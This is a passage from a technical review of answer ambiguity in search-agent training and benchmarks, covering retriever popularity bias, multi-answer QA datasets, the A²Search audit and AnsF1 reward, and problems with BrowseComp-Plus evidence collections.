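Newer studies test related biases in current retrievers, though they do not compare namesakes in the same way. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) examines a bias directly relevant to questions with several answers. A dense retriever is usually built from a language model that has already learned many facts. If that model associates a question with a particular answer, the retriever may favour passages that contain that answer.

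To test this, they wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. They first measured how much more likely the retriever's underlying model found one answer than the other, without any documents:

x = log p(known answer) − log p(other answer).

They then measured how much higher the retriever scored the sentence containing the known answer:

y = score(sentence with known answer) − score(sentence with other answer).

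For all eight retrievers, x predicted y, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, a recent model. The correlation was 0.45 for the large version of E5, the retriever family used in Search Self-play. If the retrievers responded only to the subject and the relation in the question, x would not predict y.

The effect has therefore not weakened with newer models. Avigad and colleagues expect it to grow as the underlying models learn more, but the evidence on model size is mixed, since the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding has a slightly lower correlation (0.47) than the smaller version.

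The experiment was limited because its sentences were short and artificial, its answers were single tokens (words or word pieces), and the "other answer" was often false. Avigad and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on real questions with several valid answers. All the retrievers they tested again favoured the answer their model had already learned. For "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", a retriever with this bias would tend to favour a passage about the basketball player's university over one about the university of a less famous Michael Jordan.

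Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for entries that retrievers miss regardless of the query. They took a random sample of Wikipedia entries and searched for each one using the opening paragraphs of related entries. They used whole paragraphs partly because a name alone, such as "St. Martin's Church", could mean many different churches. Each search ranked the sampled entry against 799 unrelated entries and counted as a success if the sampled entry reached the top 50.

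Chance alone would put the target there 6.25% of the time. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, averaged only about 11%. Others did better, but all eight retrievers often missed certain entries. Taghavi and colleagues could partly predict which ones before running any search, using the numbers that represent each entry (correlations of 0.64 to 0.78). This matters for a uniqueness check because if the retriever tends to miss the page for one of two namesakes, several differently worded searches can all leave it out.

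Their score measures how easy an entry is to find, which may differ from how famous it is, as the George Smith results suggest. Writing style can also affect how easily a page is found. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* describes how retrievers favor short documents and repeated names, so a short page that keeps repeating "George Smith" would have an advantage over a long one that mostly says "Smith" or "he", even if the man on the long page was better known.

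Bias towards familiar answers and easily found pages clearly persists, but it is unclear how large the gap between famous and obscure namesakes is for a 2026 retriever.

### When the model can read about every namesake

Better ranking would not be enough if the reading model ignored the extra pages. Lee and colleagues tested whether models do ignore them, using questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entries that share a name. For each name, they found two passages on similar topics about different entries and had a language model write a question with a different answer in each passage. They then looked for more answers among the other entries. The full set has 36,098 questions, with 2.9 answers on average. They tested the models on 7,220 of these, except GPT-4, which they tested on 500.

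They first gave models only passages that contained a correct answer, up to five per question, and sorted the replies into five types. A complete reply gives every answer with the person or place it belongs to, and a partial reply does this for only some of the answers. An ambiguous reply gives one answer without saying which person or place it is about. A merged reply gives several answers without properly separating the people or places they belong to. The fifth type gives no answer. The table shows the results for three of the five models, all from 2023.

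| Type of reply (%) | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.0 | 32.8 | 38.9 |
| Partial | 47.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| Ambiguous | 18.9 | 4.4 | 12.0 |
| Merged | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| No answer | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The passages for the question "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" covered Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave both men's dates. GPT-3.5 gave only Felix's and called him "Senator Grundy", so a check that used Felix's dates as the reference answer would have passed the question. Llama2-7B merged the two men into one senator whose terms were a century apart.

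The models could read the passages well enough, recovering 77% to 86% of the words in the answer when they received just one passage. But the prompt did not tell them to look for several answers. When two worked examples of complete replies were added to the prompt, GPT-4's share of complete replies rose from 38.9% to 58.6%. The prompt for the check in Search Self-play has no such examples, so it does little to make a model mention a second person.

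The top five passages from a dense retriever included, on average, only 1.2 of the passages that Lee and colleagues had marked as containing an answer. Some of the other results may also have contained answers, since they marked only one passage for each bearer of a name. Still, GPT-4 recovered 41% of the answer words when given the search results, compared with 63% when given the marked passages.

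Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, with one to three correct answers each and one to three documents for each answer. They added up to two documents containing a false answer and up to two irrelevant ones. A reply counted as correct only if it gave every correct answer and none of the false ones.

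With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the RAMDocs questions successfully, GPT-4o-mini 25% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. The same models scored between 41% and 54% on ordinary AmbigDocs questions, so the false and irrelevant documents in RAMDocs probably account for much of the difficulty. Many of the failures may therefore not come from overlooking a namesake.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of uneven evidence. They took 200 questions with two correct answers and removed all the false and irrelevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the second answer gained documents, Llama's score fell by up to 8%, although the documents still contained both answers. Wang and colleagues think the model more often gave only the better-supported answer.

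A question writer's searches easily produce this imbalance. In the George Smith run, the first two searches returned six results, three about the Alberta politician and one each about the historian, the artist and a George Wilbert Smith. A check on "Where was George Smith born?" would have had evidence of several answers, but half of the results would have pointed to the politician.

Wang and colleagues reduced the effect by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having another copy combine the replies. Each answer then had at least one reply supporting it, no matter how many documents supported the other answer. The method also raised Llama's score on the full dataset, but only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

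### Whether agents notice a second candidate

The models in these tests were given their documents, but a search agent can look for more evidence and may also be able to ask the user what they meant. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested both abilities with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 deliberately ambiguous or mistaken points. At 176 of these points, a description fits several entities.

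One question asks about an award-winning game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games. The original version named the award, which identified the game as *My Time at Sandrock*. Tao and colleagues changed the name to "an award", so *My Time at Portia* fits as well. If the agent asks a suitable question, a second model playing the user names the award. If the agent picks the wrong game, it can carry on to the next step without any sign of a mistake.

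Without a warning about ambiguity, the most accurate agent, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at detecting ambiguity, scoring 64.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions. A prompt that warned about ambiguity raised the average detection score for ten models from 45.3 to 64.9, but average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

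Tao and colleagues found that agents were often better at spotting false descriptions than descriptions that fit several entities. A false description tends to conflict with the search results. But when a description fits two games, the agent can find good evidence for one and see no sign of a problem. A RAG check can miss the ambiguity in the same way when it finds good evidence for its reference answer.

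For nine models, Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 of these points. Agents that searched and then asked the user got 93.4% right. Agents that didn't ask got 56.5% right when they searched at most three times and 51.9% when they searched more.

Success after asking is to be expected, since the user's reply was written to identify the target. Agents probably searched longer at the harder points, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra searching does harm. For anyone checking questions, the more useful figure is the 56.5% of cases in which agents that guessed early gave the intended answer, even though the questions were ambiguous or mistaken by design.

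Suppose a check passed ambiguous questions at that rate and passed 90% of the questions with one answer. If 70% of the original questions had one answer, the check would raise that share to about 79%, and roughly one accepted question in five would still be ambiguous. A RAG check could well pass ambiguous questions at a higher rate, because its documents often come from searches for the reference answer.

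### Is the famous reading the one people mean?

One defence of popularity bias is that it usually gives people what they want. Someone who asks where Michael Jordan studied probably means the basketball player. Lee and colleagues accept that when users are much more likely to mean one person with a name than any other, giving the answer for that person can be more useful than giving none. If 95 of 100 users mean the basketball player, asking all of them to clarify would inconvenience 95 people to help five.

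That is a good reason to rank his page first, but it does not make the answer unique. A search engine can reasonably put a reading with a 5% chance further down the page. A uniqueness check still has to include that reading, because the question has more than one correct answer if even one unlikely reading gives a different one.

A stronger defence is that a name used without further detail means its famous bearer. On this view, "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" has one answer, and the trombonist is irrelevant. This view has some merit, since few people would find the question ambiguous. A rule that rejected every question containing a shared name would also exclude many useful ones.

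But the convention works only when one person or place with the name is far better known than the rest. Even then, details in the question can override it, as they do in the question about the musical instrument. No George Smith is that much better known than the others. A reader can't tell from three search results which kind of name is involved, because the list looks the same whether the missing namesakes are obscure or just ranked fourth or lower.

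The defence also depends on the user having had someone in mind. In self-play training, the system chooses the answer, which may be about an obscure person. If a question writer picked one of three namesakes at random, the most famous would be the intended one only a third of the time.

Suppose the writer starts from the trombonist, searches for his biography and asks "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" The documents for the check are mostly about the trombonist, so the model gives his birthplace and the question passes. The solver then searches for the question itself, finds the president, answers "Kentucky" and gets a reward of 0. If the writer had started from the president, the question would have been just as ambiguous, but the check and the solver would probably both have answered "Kentucky". Popularity bias distorts the reward most when the writer starts from someone obscure, because the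 documents in the check are then mostly about that person, while those in the solver's search are mostly about the better-known one.

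## Multi-hop questions with more than one correct answer

Answering a multi-hop question requires several facts, with the answer to each step becoming the subject of the next. The ambiguous name in "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" is visible in the question, but a multi-hop question can be ambiguous at a middle step whose answer appears in neither the question nor the final reply.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built about 25,000 of these questions by joining single-fact questions into chains of two to four. One question in the dataset asks who owns the record label of the performer of the song "What Kind of Love". MuSiQue also supplies a breakdown of each question into steps. As *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, a placeholder such as #1 stands for the answer to an earlier step. In that notation, the question looks like this:

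| Step | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who performed "What Kind of Love"? | Rodney Crowell |
| 2 | What is the record label of #1? | Warner Bros. Records, or Columbia Records |
| 3 | Who owns #2? | Warner Music Group, or Sony Music Entertainment |

MuSiQue's reference answer to this question is Warner Music. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes the Wikipedia passages that a search agent read while answering it. Crowell, an American country singer, made three albums for Warner Bros. between 1978 and 1981 and signed to Columbia in 1986. The song came out in 1992, so Sony, which owns Columbia, is arguably the better answer.

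A choice in the middle of a chain doesn't always change the final answer. Crowell also released an album on Nonesuch Records, which belongs to Warner Music Group, so an agent that picked Nonesuch at step 2 would still reach the reference answer.

The question may have had only one answer in its original setting. MuSiQue supplies paragraphs with each question, and in the standard test a model answers from those. If the paragraphs mention only one of Crowell's labels, they support only one answer. A search agent gets the question without the paragraphs and searches all of Wikipedia, where both labels appear.

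Longer chains are more likely to be ambiguous. If each step independently had a 10% chance of a second answer that changes the ending, 19% of two-step questions and 34% of four-step questions would be ambiguous. A wrong answer at one step also affects every later step. In the DiscoBench tests of ambiguous questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the checkpoints right but only 39.8% of the whole questions, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. *MARCH* (2025), a set of 2,209 multi-hop questions chosen because they are ambiguous, was also difficult for the leading models of its time.

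### What human searchers found

The best evidence from human annotators on how common such ambiguity is covers single-fact questions. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches. More than half of the development and test questions had at least two. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November.

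Even people who were looking for extra answers missed some. For each development question, two workers searched separately and a third reviewed their answers, and 51% of these questions had several answers. Each training question had only one worker and no review, and the figure was 47%. Min and colleagues suspect that the lone workers overlooked some answers. Before review, two workers' answers to the same question overlapped only moderately, scoring 60.8 out of 100.

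### How the A²Search audit worked

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used search agents instead of human searchers. If agents attempt a question many times, some answers that differ from the reference may also be correct.

Five agents each attempted 49,938 questions 16 times, for about 3.99 million rollouts. Three of the agents were trained with Search-R1 and two with ReSearch, a similar method. The questions were MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions, 15,000 from another multi-hop dataset called 2Wiki, and 15,000 from NQ. Every search used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned the top five passages.

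Next, a language model compared each answer with the reference answer, and the software removed answers that meant the same thing. It also removed all 16 of an agent's attempts at a question if none gave the reference answer, on the assumption that the agent couldn't solve the question. It removed duplicate answers too. This left 208,829 attempts, about 5% of the original number, each with a candidate alternative answer.

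Four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI o3 and o4-mini) then judged whether each remaining rollout's search results supported its answer. The possible verdicts were "supported", "partially supported" and "not supported", and only "supported" counted as a vote. To decide how many votes to require, two of the paper's authors checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold.

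| Votes required | Answers kept | Valid according to the human check | Estimated valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

(The last column multiplies the two before it.)

Zhang and colleagues required three votes, then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to group answers that differed only in wording, such as "five" and "5". At least one alternative answer remained for 19.0% of the questions.

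| Dataset | Questions | With an alternative answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19,938 | 5,498 | 27.6% |
| NQ | 15,000 | 2,899 | 19.3% |
| 2Wiki | 15,000 | 1,076 | 7.2% |
| All | 49,938 | 9,473 | 19.0% |

2Wiki's questions are multi-hop and yet have the lowest rate, so the number of steps can't be the only factor. The kind of fact may matter more. The two 2Wiki questions that Zhang and colleagues print are about a prince's mother and the place where a woman's husband died. A person has one mother and dies in one place, but a singer can have several record labels.

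Unlike the usual RAG check, the audit tests each answer that differs from the reference, using documents from the searches that led to that answer. An alternative answer can therefore be tested even if it doesn't turn up in a search for the reference answer.

### Is 19% too low or too high?

The audit is likely to miss alternative answers. All five agents used the same index and retriever, so if the retriever tends to rank a page below fifth place, all five are likely to miss it. Their training had also rewarded them for giving a single reference answer. Unlike the workers in AmbigQA, they were not looking for other answers, and the audit found an alternative only if an agent chose it as its answer.

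The filter also discarded every attempt in the 27.4% of agent-question pairs where the agent never gave the reference answer. That makes sense when the agent couldn't find any correct answer. But suppose a question has two correct answers, and the agent finds the reference in only 5% of its attempts because the other answer is much better known. The chance that it misses the reference in all 16 attempts is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, and the filter then discards all its evidence for the better-known answer. The filter is therefore most likely to hide ambiguity when the reference answer is the more obscure one.

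For 13.2% of the questions, about 6,600, none of the agents ever gave the reference answer. The audit could not find an alternative for any of these, but they still count in the total. Without them, the overall rate would be about 22%.

By the estimates in the table, the three-vote rule also discards nearly half of the valid answers, keeping about 18,700 of the 36,500 that had at least one vote. These estimates are rough because each rests on a sample of 100. Including the discarded answers would add fewer ambiguous questions than answers, since some of these answers belong to questions that already have another alternative.

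Zhang and colleagues also applied the procedure to benchmark questions, with six attempts per agent instead of 16. The rates for MuSiQue (19.7%) and NQ (12.7%) were lower than in the main audit, which suggests that more attempts uncover more alternatives. MuSiQue's rate was lower even though its benchmark questions have longer chains, which should have raised it. By the counts in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, 48% of them have three or more steps, compared with about 28% of the training questions. But the evidence is weak, because the benchmark questions were different from those in the main audit and the rate for 2Wiki was slightly higher, at 8.6%.

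The 19% figure may also be too high. The instructions to the verifying models were lenient about interpretation: "Concise answers choosing one reasonable reading are acceptable." Some of the alternative answers that Zhang and colleagues print as examples are doubtful. These examples came from the agent they later trained, not from the audit, but they give an idea of what they accept.

One question asks who called the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy "one of the greatest thinkers". The reference answer is George Sarton, a historian of science who described Avicenna that way. The listed alternative is Oliver Leaman, who described Mulla Sadra as arguably the Muslim world's most important and influential philosopher of the past four centuries. Leaman's description excludes earlier philosophers such as Avicenna and doesn't match the quoted phrase, so a strict reader would reject him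 as an answer.

Another question asks where someone died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Both are correct and differ only in how specific they are. Whether to count the question as ambiguous depends on the purpose. For training, it makes sense to count it, because an exact-match reward would give 0 to an agent that named the palace.

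The verifying models also didn't check the reference answer. If the reference is wrong and the alternative is right, the question counts toward the 19% even though it has only one correct answer.

The 4% of accepted answers that failed the human check matter less, because even if 4% of all 19,529 accepted answers were invalid and each was the only alternative for its question, 17.4% of the questions would still have a valid alternative.

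The comparison with human searchers also suggests that the audit undercounted questions with more than one answer. Both studies drew on NQ, but the workers found several answers for 47% of the training questions, compared with 19.3% in the audit. Part of the gap comes from different standards, since the workers were told to find every plausible reading, including slightly different senses of when a film came out. Even so, the audit probably missed some alternatives, at least if more detailed versions of the same answer count. If only clearly different answers count, the true rate is harder to guess.

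The "What Kind of Love?" case shows how easily an agent can miss possible answers. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained found both Warner Music Group and Sony. But its search results also mentioned New West Records, another of Crowell's labels, and a cover of the song by Mike Walker on DreamWorks Records. The index had split the sentence about the cover, so one passage ended with "Mike Walker" and another began with "covered the song". Walker is a weak candidate because "the performer" most naturally means Crowell. But New West is as much Crowell's label as Warner Bros. is, and the agent didn't look up who owned New West.

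### A reward for more than one answer

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on the same 49,938 questions, with the alternatives added to the reference answers. An agent could now give several answers, and its reward depended on a score called AnsF1. Let *preds* be the number of answers it gives, *refs* the number of accepted answers, and *hits* the number of accepted answers it matches. Then

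precision = hits / preds

recall = hits / refs

AnsF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision falls when the agent adds wrong answers, and recall falls when it leaves out accepted ones. An attempt with at least one hit earns

r = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − AnsF1).

An attempt with no hits earns 0.1, and one that breaks the required format earns 0. Suppose the accepted answers for the record-label question are Warner and Sony, and EMI is wrong:

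| Agent's answer | Precision | Recall | AnsF1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Sony | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Warner and Sony | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warner, Sony and EMI | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Warner and EMI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| EMI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If Warner were the only reference answer, an exact-match reward would penalise "Sony", as it did "David Ruffin" in the Temptations case. AnsF1 gives "Warner" and "Sony" the same score. An agent that finds both scores higher, so it has a reason to look up the second label.

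But the reward also encourages hedging on questions with only one accepted answer. Suppose the agent has two candidates and knows that exactly one is right. Naming both gives an AnsF1 of 0.67 and a certain reward of 0.87. Naming only the likelier one, which is right with probability q, gives an expected reward of

q + 0.1(1 − q).

This is higher than 0.87 only if q is above about 85%. An agent that is 70% sure should therefore give both answers, even though the question isn't ambiguous.

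The weight of 0.4 in the reward formula controls how strong this incentive is. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 0.8, the agent gave close to one answer per question throughout training. At 0.2, the agent quickly learned to list many. They chose 0.4 as a compromise.

### How much the extra answers helped

The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent, A²Search-7B, averaged an AnsF1 score of 48.4 with exact matching on four multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for ReSearch-32B, a model more than four times its size. When an agent gives one answer to a question with one reference answer, AnsF1 is either 1 or 0.

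Zhang and colleagues also trained a control agent, SinSearch, on the same questions but with only the original reference answers. The table includes scores for the combined answers from three attempts, which lets single-answer agents give more than one answer.

| Agent | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReSearch-7B | 39.3 | 42.1 |
| SinSearch-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| ReSearch-32B | 46.2 | 48.8 |
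| A²Search-7B | 48.4 | – |

A²Search-7B is 9.1 points ahead of ReSearch-7B, but SinSearch-7B, which was trained without alternative answers, is 5.1 points ahead. Those 5.1 points must come from other differences in training, such as the choice of questions. About half of them come from 2Wiki, whose training questions were included in the training data. Multiple references can account for at most 4.0 points, a little under half of the total gain. But A²Search's advantage over SinSearch is consistent, ranging from 4.0 to 7.3 points across all four versions of the underlying model that Zhang and colleagues tried.

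Even A²Search-7B's 4.0-point lead over SinSearch-7B has two possible causes. A²Search trained with extra accepted answers, and it can give several answers to a question. The second difference helps on these benchmarks even when the agent has learned nothing about ambiguity. If an agent finds two equally likely answers and one is the reference, guessing scores 0.5 on average and listing both scores 0.67. When SinSearch-7B gets three attempts, the lead shrinks to 2.4 points.

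The gains also don't rise with the amount of ambiguity. A²Search-7B beat SinSearch-7B by 4.7 points on both MuSiQue and 2Wiki, although the audit found alternative answers for more than twice as many of MuSiQue's benchmark questions. If the gain came only from handling ambiguous questions better, it should probably have been larger on MuSiQue.

The number of answers the agent gives is another sign of hedging. The table compares how often the benchmark audit found an alternative answer with how often A²Search-7B gave more than one.

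| Benchmark | Alternative found in audit | Agent gave several answers |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| PopQA | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| NQ | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2Wiki | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% |

The agent gave several answers about twice as often as the audit found alternatives. Some of these extra answers are probably valid ones that the audit missed, and some are probably hedges. The agent gave several answers more often on the more ambiguous benchmarks, which suggests that it had learned to recognise some of the ambiguity. But MuSiQue is also where it scored lowest, so it may just have been less sure of its answers there.

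AmbigQA is a fairer test, because human searchers compiled its accepted answers and leaving out a valid alternative lowers the score. A²Search-7B scored 48.1 on it, while SinSearch-7B scored 44.6, or 45.1 when given three attempts. A²Search-7B also narrowly beat an agent trained on AmbigQA, which scored 47.5. It therefore seems to have become somewhat better at finding several valid answers, though AmbigQA's questions are mostly single-hop. One could separate this improvement from the benefit of hedging by training a third agent that can list several answers and earns the AnsF1 reward, but has only the original reference answers. Multi-hop questions that explicitly request a full list would also help, because an agent could not do well on them by matching a single reference answer.

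## BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Developers also compare finished agents using questions with supposedly unique answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp, a widely used set of 1,266 such questions, in April 2025. Each question lists several conditions and asks for the one person, place or thing that meets them all. Agents normally search the live web for the answer. BrowseComp-Plus, which another team published that August, keeps 830 of the questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Anyone can rerun a test on the same documents, but the team found the supporting documents by searching for evidence of the reference answers.

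### Writing a question backwards

According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), BrowseComp's human writers started with an answer, chose properties that together should identify it, and then asked for the thing with those properties. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

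A reader can confirm that a particular series fits by checking a few biographies. Ruling out every other series would require the biography of every actor in every short-lived series of the decade, including what their fathers did for a living, which most sources don't record.

Extra conditions do make a second answer less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 3,000 other series in the 1990s. Half were short-lived, 10% had an actor born in Tennessee, 5% had a Caribbean immigrant and 5% had an actor with a father in law enforcement for that long. If these properties are independent, the expected number of other series that fit is

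3,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.375,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31%. One more condition that a tenth of series meet would reduce that chance to about 4%. But a real writer doesn't know these percentages and has to guess when to stop adding conditions.

*FineVerify*, citing the paper by Wei and colleagues, describes BrowseComp's questions as having "a single, indisputable answer". That is a fair description of the goal, but the checks that Allabadi and colleagues recount mainly tested difficulty. Another person had to fail to answer the question correctly within ten minutes, and ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent had to fail too. As in self-play, such checks may favour ambiguous questions, because an answer naming a different series that also fitted would have counted as a failure.

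*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, gives an idea of how often careful writers miss a second answer. Ten people with master's degrees or doctorates wrote questions in the same backward way, combining conditions to make each answer unique. Removing the easy questions left 404. Zhou and colleagues then collected answers from several AI systems, including Perplexity and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and annotators checked whether any answer other than the reference also met all the conditions. They found at least one for 115 of the 404 questions (28%), and Zhou and colleagues discarded those questions.

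The share of questions without a unique answer may well be lower in BrowseComp than in BrowseComp-ZH. The Chinese questions are short, mostly 60 to 90 characters, and typically combine at least two kinds of condition, while FineVerify splits the average BrowseComp-Plus question into about 13 checks. Still, BrowseComp-ZH's questions were meant to have unique answers, and more than a quarter of them did not.

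### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

Pages and search rankings on the live web change, so two tests of the same agent can give different results. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *BrowseComp-Plus*. BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so they first had to find documents that support each answer.

BrowseComp-Plus gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its reference answer and told it to "search online for evidence that supports the answer". For each clue in the question, o3 had to list a web page and the relevant content. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passages that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least another 20 minutes before giving up.

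| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
| o3 supplied evidence | 1,142 |
| All cited pages could be downloaded | 1,005 |
| Passed the annotators' check | 830 |

BrowseComp-Plus also includes distractors, documents meant to make the right ones harder to find. To find them, GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler queries without seeing the answer, and a Google search service returned up to 100 results for each query. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with evidence for the reference answer and about 76 distractors.

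The annotators found ambiguous questions, and Chen and colleagues removed 13 of them. One asked for the username of the person who wrote a certain story on an internet forum. The reference answer was correct, but the forum credited the story to three usernames. Another faulty question asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

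Thirteen is about 1% of the 1,005 questions that reached the annotators, far below the 28% in BrowseComp-ZH. But Zhou and colleagues gave their annotators a list of rival answers to examine, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs one answer and the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues' annotators would notice a rival mainly if it appeared on the pages they were already reading.

To test the collection, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents were also sufficient to answer the rest. This is essentially a RAG check using documents selected with the answer already known. It is very good evidence that the questions can be answered, but the result would be the same if a question had a second correct answer that those documents don't mention.

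### Can the collection leave out a second answer?

Suppose two television series fit the question about the 1990s. The collection has evidence on every condition for the reference series, because the annotators rejected any question that lacked such evidence. It includes pages about the other series only if the searches for distractors happened to find them or if they were among another question's documents.

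Those searches started from the question, so they could in principle find either series. But each simplified query covers only a small part of the question. In Chen and colleagues' prompt, the example question about a humorous fictional character becomes queries such as "Which TV shows had fewer than 50 episodes?" Thousands of shows would qualify, and 100 search results can't include them all.

An agent would also need evidence on every condition to be sure that the second series fits. The collection has all of that evidence for the reference answer by design, but it may lack some for the second series. If it had an 80% chance of covering each condition for that series, independently of the others, it would cover all of them 33% of the time for a question with five conditions and 5% of the time for one with 13.

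Omitting the second series altogether does little harm to a comparison between agents. None of them can find it, so the question works as if it had one answer, except for an agent that remembers the second series from training. A MuSiQue question works in much the same way when a model receives only the supplied paragraphs.

Partial coverage is worse, because an agent may find evidence that the second series meets most of the conditions, reasonably settle on it and get no credit. The grading model can't correct this, because its prompt describes the reference answer as "precise and unambiguous" and forbids it to argue for any other answer. The full ambiguity returns if someone uses the 830 questions with the live web or trains an agent on them with a larger index.

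Nobody has established that the distractors are irrelevant. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a new way of publishing web pages for AI systems, says that they "cannot be verified as non-contributing" and leaves them out of its test collection. This avoids labelling useful documents as irrelevant, but it also removes the documents most likely to support a different answer, which makes the collection even more one-sided.

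Even a carefully reviewed benchmark can define uniqueness by its own evidence. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is built on about 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data. In the last review of each question, an annotator with doctoral-level training confirms that the answer is "uniquely determined by the referenced evidence". In the notation used earlier, this shows that |A_E| = 1, but not that |A| = 1.

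Search researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) tests search systems on collections too large for people to judge every document. Assessors judge only a pool of the top results from the participating systems, and the scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document outside the pool. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when they expanded their collection to about 9.8 million documents. The dense retrievers' scores fell, but the scoring counted any new document in the top ranks as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these documents may have contained useful evidence. A TREC pool at least combines results from many systems searching for the topic, whereas the supporting documents in BrowseComp-Plus come from searches for one known answer.

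### The FineVerify audit

FineVerify's main purpose is to help an agent choose among its own answers, but the method can also expose faulty questions. It has four steps:

1. A model splits the question into separate checks, each covering one requirement.
2. An agent attempts the question several times, and each attempt produces a candidate answer.
3. For each candidate, a verifier searches for evidence and marks every check "supported", "not found" or "contradicted".
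4. The candidate's score is the share of checks marked "supported".

Normally the process stops as soon as a candidate scores 1. For the audit, the researchers turned this off so the verifier would test every candidate. They flagged a question if its reference answer failed a check or if two or more different answers each scored 1. Two of the researchers then examined each flagged question independently, using web search if necessary, and counted an error only if both agreed.

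In a random sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, they confirmed 10 errors. Four were mistakes in the question. For example, one asked for a mosque near a hospital established after 1930, but the hospital near the reference answer existed before 1927. The other six had more than one accepted answer:

| What the question asks for | Reference answer | Other answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An esports player's previous team | Jin Air Green Wings | Ever8 Winners; Seoul |
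| A book about an addictive substance made from a flower | *In the Arms of Morpheus* | *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon* |
| The author of several papers on mushrooms | Jacek Rojowski | Bożena Muszyńska |
| The first name of an explorer | Sadiq | Muhammad; M. |
| The name of a pastor | Eno Ebele Jerry | Eno Ebele Eze; Eno Ene-Obong |
| The name of a field | Peaceful Valley | Peaceful Valley Gardens |

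(The full title of the first book is longer.)

Only the first three questions have answers that refer to different things. In the other three, the answers are different names for the same person or place. These name variants can still affect scores. A grader would probably accept "Peaceful Valley Gardens" but might well reject "Muhammad" when the reference is "Sadiq".

The audit therefore found more than one answer for 3% of the sampled questions, or 1.5% if name variants don't count. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 6% and 0.3% to 4%, respectively. These intervals account for sampling error but not for second answers that the audit missed.

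### Three correct teams

The esports question describes the annual world championship of the video game *League of Legends* without naming it. It then refers to a record for the shortest game and to two players who used an unusual pair of characters. Both players had transferred to one of the teams involved in the record. The task is to name the team that the younger player "was previously on".

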